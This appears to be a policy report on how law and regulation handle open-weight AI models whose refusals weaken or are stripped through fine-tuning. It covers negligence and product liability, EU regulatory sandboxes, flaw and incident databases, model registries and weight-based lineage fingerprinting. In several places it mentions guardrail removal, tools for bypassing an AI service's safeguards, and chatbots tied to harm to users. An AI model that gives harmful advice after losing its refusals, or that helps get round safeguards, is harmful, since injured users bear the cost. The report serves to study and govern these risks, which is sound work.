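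The power to create the defence has been in force since 29 June, but the defence won't protect anybody until ministers make regulations and authorise the tester. They can attach conditions and charge fees, which could put off an independent developer. The defence can cover the new child abuse offence and several offences of creating or possessing illegal images, but not the offence of making or supplying a tool for intimate images. A university team that published such a tool for other researchers therefore couldn't rely on the defence.

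The EU's Omnibus has no equivalent authorisation scheme. Its prohibition on child abuse material allows legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, so a researcher's legal position may vary between member states.

### Few cases against individual developers

There appears to be no reported case of a court punishing an independent developer, or ordering one to pay damages, simply for publishing an open model without guardrails. In the closest criminal case, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat for how they had designed their app, not for publishing a modified model.

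San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in August 2024. The complaint named several companies and one individual, and included placeholders for dozens of defendants the city couldn't yet identify. The case is about running services for the public, so it doesn't establish whether someone who only uploaded a model's weights would be liable.

Microsoft had more success identifying individuals. In February 2025 it named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in a lawsuit over tools for bypassing the guardrails on its AI service. Microsoft alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials. A hobbyist who alters a lawfully downloaded model doesn't need to steal anything or break into another company's computers, so the same legal claims would generally fail.

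A lawsuit about a closed chatbot is more relevant to negligence. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue, including those for negligence and defective products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

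### How a negligence claim would work

In English and American law, a person who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage the law recognises. The details vary between countries.

Suppose the start-up fine-tunes an open model on pharmacies' documents and sells the pharmacies a chatbot for their customers. Before fine-tuning, the model usually refused to say whether two particular medicines were safe together and told people to ask a pharmacist. The modified model says they are safe together. A customer believes it, takes both and ends up in hospital.

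The start-up probably owed the customer a duty of care. It supplied a product for people with questions about medicines and could foresee that a bad answer might injure one of them. A hobbyist who published the same model for general use would have a stronger argument that the injured person was too remote to be owed a duty.

The customer then has to show that the start-up was careless. A court would consider what a reasonable developer would have done, and American judges sometimes compare costs with a formula from a 1947 case. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

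B < P × L

If there was a 1 in 2,000 chance of an injury costing €1 million, the expected loss was €500. A refusal test that cost €200 and would have prevented the injury was therefore worth running. Researchers had shown by 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so the start-up would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. A clear warning on the original model's card would further weaken its defence.

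The customer also has to prove that the carelessness made the difference. An expert could put the same question to both versions of the model many times. If the original gave the dangerous answer in 5 of 100 attempts and the modified version in 70, the chance that the weakened refusals were responsible would be roughly:

(70 − 5) ÷ 70 = 93%

Civil courts usually require a probability above 50%, so this would be strong evidence. But if the original had given the dangerous answer 40 times, the figure would be only 43%, and the claim might fail even though the start-up had made its model much less safe. The calculation assumes that a careful start-up would have restored the original refusals. A court would also consider other evidence, such as what the customer already knew.

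The hospital treatment is the easiest part to prove, because courts readily recognise physical injury as damage but are more cautious about distress or purely financial loss. This claim can't be brought unless someone is hurt, however careless the start-up was.

### Where the proof fails

The pharmacy example is unusually favourable to the injured person. The product has an identifiable seller, both versions of the model still exist, and the conversation may be in the start-up's records. A claim about a model that passed through several hands would be much harder to prove.

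If several people modified the model in turn before a start-up built an app on it, each could blame someone else. An expert could test the intermediate versions, but the hub that hosted them might have deleted them. The injured person may then be unable to show which change caused the harm, or whether several did.

Missing records are another difficulty. In the Belgian case, the man's widow had his messages with the chatbot. If a person runs a model at home and deletes the conversation, no company has another copy. A start-up may also delete its logs quickly to protect privacy. Without the exact exchange, an expert can show how the model tends to respond, but not what it told the user.

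Deliberate misuse can also break the legal link between a developer and an injury. If a fraudster uses a hobbyist's model to write scam messages, a court may hold only the fraudster responsible. The victim would have a better claim against a hobbyist who had advertised the model for fraud.

Even a strong claim is worth little against someone who is anonymous or has no money. Suppose that a model causes €1 million of harm, the victim has a 10% chance of identifying its developer and winning, and the developer can pay only €20,000:

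10% × €20,000 = €2,000

The developer would expect to pay €2,000 for €1 million of harm, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them little financial reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could help with start-ups, because an insurer might require a refusal test before covering one, but an anonymous hobbyist wouldn't buy insurance.

The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend largely on each country's rules.

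### Liability without proof of carelessness

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, avoids one of these difficulties. The injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its manufacturer was careless. The directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

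A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The start-up would be the manufacturer of the pharmacy chatbot, because it built and sold the finished product. It couldn't avoid liability by showing that it had tested as carefully as other start-ups. The original developer might also be liable if it had supplied the model commercially and the model already had the defect. It wouldn't be liable if it could show that the defect probably arose during fine-tuning.

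The directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, as its manufacturer. If product-safety law defines a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer hadn't foreseen in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

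This definition suits the loss of guardrails much better than the one-third test for model providers in the AI Act guidelines, because it depends on added risk rather than compute. However, a modifier isn't liable if the injury came from a part of the product the modification didn't affect.

Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help against a start-up that keeps its test results secret. They are less useful if nobody kept a record or the manufacturer can't be found.

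Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that they didn't use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they didn't use for work at all. A woman who developed depression after someone made a sexual deepfake of her might qualify if she could show that a defect in the product caused her depression. Humiliation or the invasion of her privacy would not be enough on its own.

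### Why free software is excluded

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository doesn't by itself count as supplying a product, but charging for it does, and so does collecting users' personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

There is a good case for this exclusion. Volunteers who earn nothing from a program can't cover the cost of insurance by raising its price, and they can't check how thousands of strangers will use it. Liability without fault would be especially discouraging because even careful volunteers could be held liable. Some would stop publishing, and the companies, hospitals and universities that rely on their work would lose it.

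The exclusion also leaves many injured people with someone to sue. If the start-up builds its chatbot on a free model, it is liable for defects in that model as well as in its own work. This is sensible, because the start-up chose the model, knows what its customers will use it for and can include the cost of testing and insurance in its price.

The gap appears when no business stands between the free model and the injury. If someone downloads the hobbyist's model, runs it at home and gets hurt by following its advice, there may be no manufacturer to sue under the directive. Without one, the injured person would have to sue for negligence, with all its problems of proof. The same could happen with the university team's model.

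It is less clear whether the directive covers a large laboratory's free release. If the laboratory gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service, a court could decide that it acted commercially. The court might also have to decide whether weights alone count as software, since the directive does not treat information as a product. The answers would matter much more for a foreign laboratory with valuable assets than for a hobbyist without any.

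Abolishing the exclusion would make the hobbyist liable in theory, but it wouldn't identify the hobbyist or provide money for compensation. Most of the liability would fall on people who publish under their own names. A narrower change could remove the exclusion only for people who knowingly strip out safeguards and publish the result for general use. That would spare most volunteers, although victims would still struggle to collect compensation from anyone who published anonymously.

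## What would a regulatory sandbox offer an independent developer?

In a regulatory sandbox, a developer tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, and gets advice and some protection from fines. This might help the start-up in the test cases discover that fine-tuning has weakened its model's refusals. Bans and liability give the start-up a reason to be careful, but they don't help it find this out.

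### From drug trials to financial apps

The idea of a regulatory sandbox came from Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who based it on clinical trials of medicines. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in 2016, for companies whose digital products didn't fit the existing financial rules. According to Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, its aims were to show these companies how the rules applied to them and to bring more competitors into the market.

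Other regulators soon copied the scheme. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reported sandboxes in 57 countries. But regulators use the word "sandbox" loosely. Ahern knew of financial sandboxes in 19 EU member states in 2024, while *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) finds them in only 11 of the 30 European Economic Area countries. The difference probably comes from the definition, since the second count separates schemes that supervise live tests from those that only give advice.

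### What happens in an AI sandbox

Article 3(55) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled scheme run by a public authority responsible for the Act. People who offer, or plan to offer, an innovative AI system can develop, train, validate and test it there for a limited time, under supervision and according to an agreed plan. Testing may take place in real-world conditions.

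*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) divides the procedure into 29 activities. The main stages in the amended Act are simpler (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The start-up with the pharmacy chatbot, for example, might want to test it before putting it on sale.

The start-up applies to a national authority, which should decide within three months. Small firms pay nothing, apart from any exceptional costs. They can also apply with a customer, such as a pharmacy chain.

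The start-up and the authority then agree on a plan that sets the aims, conditions, methods and length of the test. The plan might let two pharmacies use the chatbot for three months while a pharmacist checks its answers. It could also have the start-up compare the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, although the Act doesn't specifically require this.

During the test, the authority gives advice and looks for risks, particularly to health, safety and fundamental rights. If it finds a significant risk that the start-up can't reduce, it can suspend or end the test.

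After the sandbox test, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did and what the results were. Other regulators must count the report in the start-up's favour when they check the product, which may speed up the assessment of a high-risk system. The authority can publish the report only if the start-up agrees.

### Relief from fines, but not from liability

A participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't receive an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act. The protection covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the system and gave guidance on how to comply. A consumer protection agency that took no part could still fine the participant.

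Anyone injured by a sandbox test can still sue the developer. If a start-up's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, the start-up owes the same compensation as it would outside the sandbox. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports criticism that this liability may deter developers from joining. But if the start-up were immune, customers injured by its test would go uncompensated. Relief from administrative fines also doesn't protect developers from criminal prosecution.

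The relief is also limited, because the AI Act already excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. A start-up that only tests its chatbot in the office therefore doesn't risk a fine under the Act, and the protection starts to matter when pharmacies try the chatbot on their customers.

Participants still have to obey the Act, which Ahern gives as one reason developers may stay away. Buscemi and colleagues think authorities may sometimes grant temporary exemptions, for example from documentation duties. Ahern's reading fits the text better, because Article 57 removes the fines but leaves the duties in place.

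On 4 December 2026, member states adopted more generous common principles for sandboxes of every kind, under which companies may get temporary exemptions from specific rules (The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026)). But these principles are a recommendation, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes as non-binding, and they can't suspend a duty in the AI Act.

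### Which sandboxes are open?

The AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Several states may share a sandbox, and small firms get priority access.

The EU's AI Office may also open an EU-wide sandbox, again with priority for smaller firms. The law firm CMS expected the sandbox in the original proposal to operate from 2028, but the final law sets no date and leaves the decision to the AI Office. It would cover only systems the office supervises. According to the European Parliament, those include systems built by the same company or group that made the underlying general-purpose model. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model would normally have to use a national sandbox, so the EU-wide one would do little for most developers who modify models.

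Spain's sandbox is the clearest example of a working one. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that it opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In the August 2025 count, five other states were setting up sandboxes and 16 had announced no plans. The Regulatory Review still counted only one working sandbox in May 2026, perhaps relying on the same research. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) says that Denmark's was operating too, so the total depends partly on what counts as a working sandbox.

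Many governments are behind on implementing the AI Act as a whole. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) found that only four of 21 member states surveyed had a national AI law in force by June. Finland, one of the four, still needed a separate bill for its sandbox.

Outside Europe, Hong Kong has a sandbox for agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks). In August 2026, Hong Kong selected 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners to test 36 uses, including fraud prevention and risk management (Cheng, 2026, *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*). An independent developer would probably need to partner with a bank or insurer to take part.

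British regulators also admit AI developers to sandboxes. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 37% of applications to its sandbox and a related advice service involved AI, up from 31% in 2025. Of the firms using these services, 92% were first-time users, so the schemes seem to reach newcomers.

The medicines regulator announced a sandbox for mental health technologies in November (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). This sandbox is closer to the harm in the Chai case, but a company that sells a chatbot as a companion might not think to approach a medicines regulator.

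### More investment, but little evidence on safety

The best study of a financial sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), examines funding. Companies entered the British sandbox at different times, so the study compares those that had already entered with those that would enter later. This makes the comparison fairer, because the later entrants were also promising enough for the FCA to accept them. The study also compares entrants with similar companies outside the scheme.

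Cornelli and colleagues estimate that companies raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, or about $700,000 over two years. Their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. According to the working-paper version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), the regulator's guidance helped most where the founders had no regulatory experience. That suggests a start-up without a lawyer could gain more from a sandbox than a large company.

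Simpler comparisons give much larger effects. The Future of Life Institute repeats a claim that companies that completed the British tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Much of that difference could reflect which companies the regulator admitted and which of them succeeded, so the 15% estimate is more believable.

Hellmann and colleagues found evidence that the British sandbox also benefited companies outside it. But Ahern notes that governments have reported mixed effects on competition, and that a sandbox takes a lot of staff time to help a few companies. An advice service can answer questions from many more companies.

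None of these results shows that customers were safer. Investors may have treated admission to the sandbox as a sign of quality, whatever the test found. Critics cited by The Regulatory Review argue that a sandbox can make a product look properly regulated without dealing with the wider risks.

AI sandboxes have so far produced mostly documents. Spain's authority used its experience with the first systems to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. The guidelines can help developers who never enter the sandbox, but they don't show whether the 12 systems became safer. The EU will get more evidence once national authorities start publishing the AI Act's required yearly reports, which must cover incidents and lessons learned.

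### Why a regulator might set a limit and move it

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) makes a theoretical argument for sandboxes. In its mathematical model, a developer works on a technology that will prove either beneficial or harmful, and keeps deciding whether to continue as they learn more. The regulator can't see what the developer has learned, and doesn't know how quickly the developer will learn or whether anyone can learn about the harm in advance.

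The model assumes that the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same information. One possible reason is that other people suffer part of the harm. Suppose that offering a chatbot to more customers would bring €10 million in benefits if it is safe and cause €100 million in harm if it isn't. The developer gets all the benefits but would pay for only €20 million of the harm. If p is the probability that the chatbot is safe, the developer expects to gain by continuing when:

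p × €10 million > (1 − p) × €20 million, or p > 67%

The regulator counts all the harm, so it would want to continue only when:

p × €10 million > (1 − p) × €100 million, or p > 91%

The developer will stop if its confidence falls below 67%, and the regulator would agree, so there is no reason to interfere. But between 67% and 91%, the developer will carry on even though a regulator with the same facts would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". It is especially dangerous when harm is rare but severe, because each month without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident.

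The proposed solution lets the developer experiment freely up to a fixed limit and then makes it stop, whatever it believes. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of development works less well because, in the worst case, the developer stays just confident enough to keep developing and paying the tax, and the losses to society have no upper bound. The fixed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, however the developer's learning turns out, though another policy might do better in a particular case.

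The regulator can learn from the test too, and it should adjust the limit as its own confidence changes. In the pharmacy test, the authority might allow 200 customers at first, read the conversations and then allow 2,000. It shouldn't raise the limit just because the start-up says the chatbot is safe. A regulator without the expertise to judge the results would have to keep the limit low.

This is a good argument for having a limit, but it isn't evidence about existing sandboxes. The best policy in the model includes an up-front fee, whereas EU sandboxes are free for small firms. The model also leaves out liability imposed after harm occurs, which might already give the developer a reason to stop earlier.

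### A test can end, but published weights stay out

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that development can't be undone, which is also true of publishing weights. But they also assume that development advances in small steps, so a regulator can stop it at any point. Publishing weights is a single large step. A regulator can't allow 200 downloads and then stop the model from spreading, because any of those 200 people can pass the file on.

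For an open-weight model, the sandbox's limit has to apply before publication. A sandbox plan could require the developer to keep the weights on its own servers during the test, as in a staged release, and to publish them only after the authority has seen the results.

The EU's sandbox rules cover AI systems, and a file of model weights on its own probably isn't one. The European Commission's draft rules of December 2025 describe sandboxes as a place to test systems before they reach the market, and The Regulatory Review reports that systems already on sale wouldn't be eligible. A start-up that noticed a problem after launching its chatbot couldn't enter a sandbox with that version.

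An exit report also covers only the version of the model that was tested. If the start-up published its weights after a successful test, someone else could remove the refusals the next day, and the report would not describe the altered copy. The plan for an open release would therefore have to include a tampering test.

Sandboxes could also admit only a small fraction of new models. Spain's sandbox began with 12 systems, while people publish about 200 new models derived from Qwen every day. Even if every member state ran a sandbox ten times as large as Spain's, together they would have room for about 3,200 models, or roughly 16 days' worth of Qwen derivatives. Most of those models don't need supervision, but a regulator would need some other way to find the ones that do.

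### Who would apply?

Sandboxes mostly attract careful developers, because entry is voluntary and applicants must identify themselves and submit a plan. An anonymous hobbyist who removes guardrails on purpose would have to reveal their identity and would learn nothing new. The hobbyist also has few duties under the AI Act, and so has little need for relief from its fines.

A university team has little reason to apply to a sandbox for its own work, because the AI Act exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research. It could still help test a start-up's product, since a team that studies weakened guardrails would know what to look for. Under the Act, sandboxes should make it easy for individual researchers and research laboratories to get involved.

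The foreign laboratory could apply if it wanted to sell an app in the EU. If the app used the laboratory's own model, it might qualify for the AI Office's sandbox, unlike the start-up. But testing the app would not affect weights the laboratory had already published at home.

The start-up gains most because it can act on what the test finds. It controls its product, wants customers to trust it and doesn't know that its model has changed. If the authority asks it to put the same dangerous questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, the start-up can find out which ones the model no longer refuses and restore those refusals before launch. This helps it more than the relief from fines, since a chatbot that isn't high-risk has few duties under the Act.

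Even so, many start-ups may not apply. The Regulatory Review reports doubts about whether small firms have the legal expertise to apply and to handle continuing supervision. Ahern adds that companies worry about confidentiality and that the exit report doesn't create a legal presumption that the product complies with the Act. A company can get that presumption by following official technical standards instead. It can also test a high-risk system on real users outside a sandbox, and its test plan normally counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days.

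Regulators could also draw the wrong conclusions from a sandbox, because careful developers are more likely to apply. If all 12 participants tested their models properly, regulators would still know little about the start-ups that didn't apply. An authority could reduce this bias by inviting companies that hadn't thought of applying, for instance through the model hubs or cloud services they use.

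### Testing without a full sandbox

Buscemi and colleagues propose an open-source framework, the Sandbox Configurator, that would let more developers run the tests. Tests for AI systems are currently scattered among many tools that are hard to install and compare. The framework would assemble suitable tests for a particular product, and companies could use it either in an official sandbox or for self-assessment.

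With shared tools, an independent developer could run the tests without filing an application, hiring a lawyer or even giving their name. But a regulator would have little reason to trust results the developer produced alone. Shared tools are therefore better for finding accidental damage than for proving to others that a model is safe.

*Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that could make such results easier to check. The team, led from Tampere University in Finland, designed it for companies, universities and individual researchers, who register and get approval to use particular services. Its design includes fine-tuning and evaluation, and it logs what users do. The prototype is open source, so another university or a regulator could run its own copy.

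This is a technical sandbox, which provides a place to run tests but no legal relief. The study describes how the platform's developers built it with advice from three companies, so it doesn't show that using the platform makes models safer. A similar platform could still suit the university team in the test cases, because other scientists could query the team's unguarded model on its servers without the team publishing the weights.

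Nobody appears to have proposed an official sandbox specifically for testing modified models before they are published. Such a sandbox could work through a model hub. The modifier would upload the model privately, the hub would compare its refusals with those of the original, and the modifier could repair any damage before publishing.

A regulator could develop the questions for this comparison with a small group of start-ups in a conventional sandbox. The FCA did something similar with companies planning to issue stablecoins, which are digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. It brought them together to try out proposed rules and used the evidence to develop its policy. A trial with start-ups that fine-tune open models could show which questions detect lost refusals and how often they raise false alarms. Thousands of developers could then use the finished test without entering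 the sandbox.

The EU already has some places to do this work. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commission and member states are spending over €220 million over five years on four testing facilities, which specialise in farming, healthcare, manufacturing and cities. The healthcare facility could test the pharmacy chatbot, but none of the four is an obvious place to test a general-purpose model.

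Developers would also need some assurance that testing won't worsen their legal position. The safe harbour for modifiers could provide this by extending to anyone who finds a fault, fixes it and passes a second test before release.

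## What can a public database of algorithmic risks do?

A public database could help many more developers than a sandbox, which helps only those who enter it. Any start-up could look up the open model it planned to use and learn that fine-tuning tends to weaken the model's refusals. Few existing databases contain that kind of information, and the term "database" covers records with very different contents.

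### Five kinds of record

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, and the customer ends up in hospital. A register of AI systems would list the chatbot, and a registry of models would list the open model underneath it. An incident database would describe what happened to the customer. A catalogue of risks would contain only a general heading, such as "false information". A flaw report would describe the model's tendency to stop refusing such questions after fine-tuning, and somebody could file it before anyone got hurt.

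The EU's database of high-risk systems and China's algorithm register both list systems, using information that companies submit. As McKernon, Glasser and colleagues explain in *AI Model Registries* (2024), Chinese rules cover algorithms that generate content or can influence public opinion. The provider must submit its name, the field of use and a self-assessment within 10 days of publication. China's register had several thousand entries by 2025. There is little to register in the EU's database yet, because the rules that define most high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

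Most government registries of models are still proposals. The closest working equivalent is Hugging Face's listing of more than three million models, where uploaders decide how much to disclose.

The best-known incident databases are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Volunteers submit reports to the first, and the second groups news articles about the same event, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues screened the OECD's records and removed duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents between 2016 and early September 2026. They found another 2,872 in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection.

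The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into 24 types. A developer can use it as a checklist, but it contains no information about particular models.

Flaw reports follow the example of software security, where a public list called CVE gives each known vulnerability a number. Researchers and software companies have contributed well over 250,000 entries. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) distinguishes such lists, which describe possible weaknesses, from incident databases, which record what happened and to whom.

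AI has a small counterpart, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which takes reports about any AI system. But nobody knows how many AI flaws people have reported in total. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 separate reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. They consider AI "decades behind" software in this respect.

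### How an entry could change what a start-up does

A flaw report is the most useful of these records for a careless developer. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a popular open model on harmless customer-service data and finds that it now answers questions about dangerous drug combinations. The researcher reports the model's exact version, the kind of training data and the test questions. A second researcher gets the same result, and the database's staff publish an entry with advice on what to check.

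The start-up then has to find the entry. Few small developers would think to search for it, since Longpre and colleagues found that even many AI researchers didn't know where to report flaws. A notice on the model's download page would work better. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests letting developers subscribe to reports, so that Meta, for example, would automatically receive every one tagged "Llama 3.3". A start-up could subscribe to reports about its base model.

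After reading the entry, the start-up can run the test questions on its own version and restore the lost refusals before launch. If it ignores the entry and a customer gets hurt, the entry would count against the start-up just as a warning on the model card would, both in a negligence claim and under the knowledge test that Williams and colleagues propose.

Reports may also matter under the EU's ban on undressing apps. Under the preamble to the AI Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers should correct "observed or reported misuse". A public report would therefore make it harder for a provider to claim it didn't know about a problem.

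An obscure database would have much less legal effect. A court is unlikely to find a start-up careless for missing an entry that few similar companies would have looked for. A regulator could change that by telling businesses to check a specific database before they release a modified model.

### Has anyone shown that it works?

There appears to be no documented case of someone who modified a model repairing it because of a database entry. The available evidence comes from other kinds of public disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an independent audit that published gaps in AI systems' error rates, which the providers then narrowed. In software, Arora and others found in 2010 that companies released fixes faster once a flaw became public.

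These results make it plausible that publicity changes behaviour, but all three concern named organisations with reputations to protect. The same is true of a start-up that sells to pharmacies, but not of an anonymous hobbyist, who may even welcome a database entry confirming that the model no longer refuses anything.

Some evidence also suggests that companies often do little with information about incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved filed with the American securities regulator. Only 1% of the incidents led to a change in the next filing that referred to the incident itself. This is stronger evidence about what companies tell investors than about whether they fixed their products. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) studied responses directly, using 9,705 news articles from incident databases, but could include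 only responses reported in the media.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) warns that collecting incident reports doesn't reduce risk by itself. Somebody has to work out what went wrong and change something. For a modified model, that means turning the incident into a test that the next person to modify a model can run.

### The 2024 proposal for national model registries

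McKernon and colleagues want each national government to keep a registry of the most powerful models. A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, and then confirm or update the entry twice a year. Each entry would identify the developer and describe the model's size, architecture, training data, compute, openness and purposes. It would also include the results of any safety tests and describe how the developer protects the model and monitors it after release.

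The proposal gives example thresholds, chosen to lie just above the models of early 2024. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations
- its training used at least 10^14 tokens, or 100 trillion
- it uses at least 10^12 active parameters, or one trillion
- its training used at least 10^23 operations, and either the training data came mainly from a high-risk field or somebody has shown that the model makes dangerous work in that field easier.

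The high-risk fields include biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

Kimi K3.1 Pro might not meet any of the first three conditions. Its 104 billion active parameters are about a tenth of the third threshold, and it would need 100 trillion training tokens to meet the second. The last condition has a much wider reach. A model with eight billion parameters, the most common size among models without guardrails, would pass 10^23 operations if its developer had trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

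6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

The main question for such a model would be whether anyone had shown that it made an attack easier. McKernon and colleagues accepted that tests of dangerous abilities weren't yet reliable enough to show this, and used compute, data and model size as substitutes.

The registry would record models without licensing them or setting safety standards. Developers who failed to register could face fines, but the main pressure to register would come from their customers. Businesses would have to check that any model above the thresholds was on the registry before using it or selling access to it. The public could look up whether a developer had registered a model, but most of the technical details would stay confidential.

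This arrangement could put some pressure on a foreign laboratory, because domestic businesses would have to avoid its unregistered models. It would do less about modified copies. A developer could list related models as one family and submit a full new entry only when a version exceeded the family's previous best by a set margin, such as 20%, in size, compute, data or a dangerous ability. Removing a model's refusals barely affects its size, compute or data. It might raise the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, because the model would now answer the questions, but somebody would have to rerun the test.

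The start-up could also follow the rule by confirming that the original developer had registered the base model, then weaken that model's refusals through fine-tuning without noticing. An anonymous hobbyist couldn't register, because the proposal requires every developer of a qualifying model to be a recognised legal entity.

### Following a model through its copies

A warning about a base model is much more useful if it also reaches people who use models built from it. *FLARE-AI* includes a free reporting tool that can send a report to the affected model's developer, security agencies and incident databases at once. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning.

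To track those flaws, a database needs a record of each model's ancestry, but the ancestry records on Hugging Face are voluntary and unverified. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research showing that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. The start-up can still look up warnings about the model it downloaded. But if that model is a modified copy with no recorded parent, the start-up won't see warnings about the original.

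A registry could also store a fingerprint of each model file. The usual kind, a cryptographic hash, is a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Identical files always produce the same code, but changing one weight out of eight billion changes about half of the code's bits, so the new code looks unrelated to the original. Hashes are designed this way so that people can check whether anyone has altered a file. A registry could therefore use them to find exact copies of a model, but not fine-tuned versions or even copies that someone has only compressed to run on a home computer.

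Bin Adil and Aamir instead compare the weights. One of their measures treats samples of the two models' weights as long lists of numbers, x and y, and calculates how closely the lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|)

If a model had only two weights, 3 and 4, and fine-tuning changed them to 3.1 and 3.9, its hash would change completely, but its similarity to the original would be about 0.9996. An unrelated model with weights of 4 and −3 would score 0. In a real test, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

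Their tool takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer because it reads only a small part of each file. In a test on 15 real models, it found the right parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates and produced no false matches in 107 other comparisons. The test was small, but Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, also identified descendants from weights alone after fine-tuning, compression and the removal of some weights.

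A determined person can still hide a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberate evasion can defeat fingerprints once thought reliable, and that comparing weights can't detect distillation, because a model trained to imitate another doesn't inherit its weights. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that identifies a model by the internal patterns behind its refusals. This method survives ordinary fine-tuning but is vulnerable to attacks on the guardrails, so it may fail on the models a regulator most wants to trace.

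Tracing is less reliable when an investigator can't inspect the weights, for instance because the start-up only sells access to its model. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to given pieces of text. At best it found the right parent 74% of the time, when the researchers tested it with the same examples they had used for fine-tuning. If every step had that chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of correctly tracing three generations would be:

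0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 = 41%

Image models raise similar problems. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) reports that a method based on comparing generated pictures matched heavily restyled versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the wrong release in 359 of 360 tests.

Even a perfect family tree would only identify the original, and somebody would still have to compare the two models' refusals.

### What current law makes public

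Under the EU AI Act, providers must register most stand-alone high-risk systems in a public database. *Annex VIII* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the information they must submit, including their name, address and contact details. The database covers high-risk systems, so neither a file of weights on a model hub nor an ordinary chatbot would appear there. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a separate list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which should include the largest open models but not small modifications of them.

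The Omnibus kept registration but simplified one part of it. A provider may conclude that a system used in a high-risk field, such as recruitment, isn't high-risk because its task is so limited. The provider must still register it, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it offers the system. The public can therefore see that a company has exempted its product and which exception it used, but not its reasoning. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

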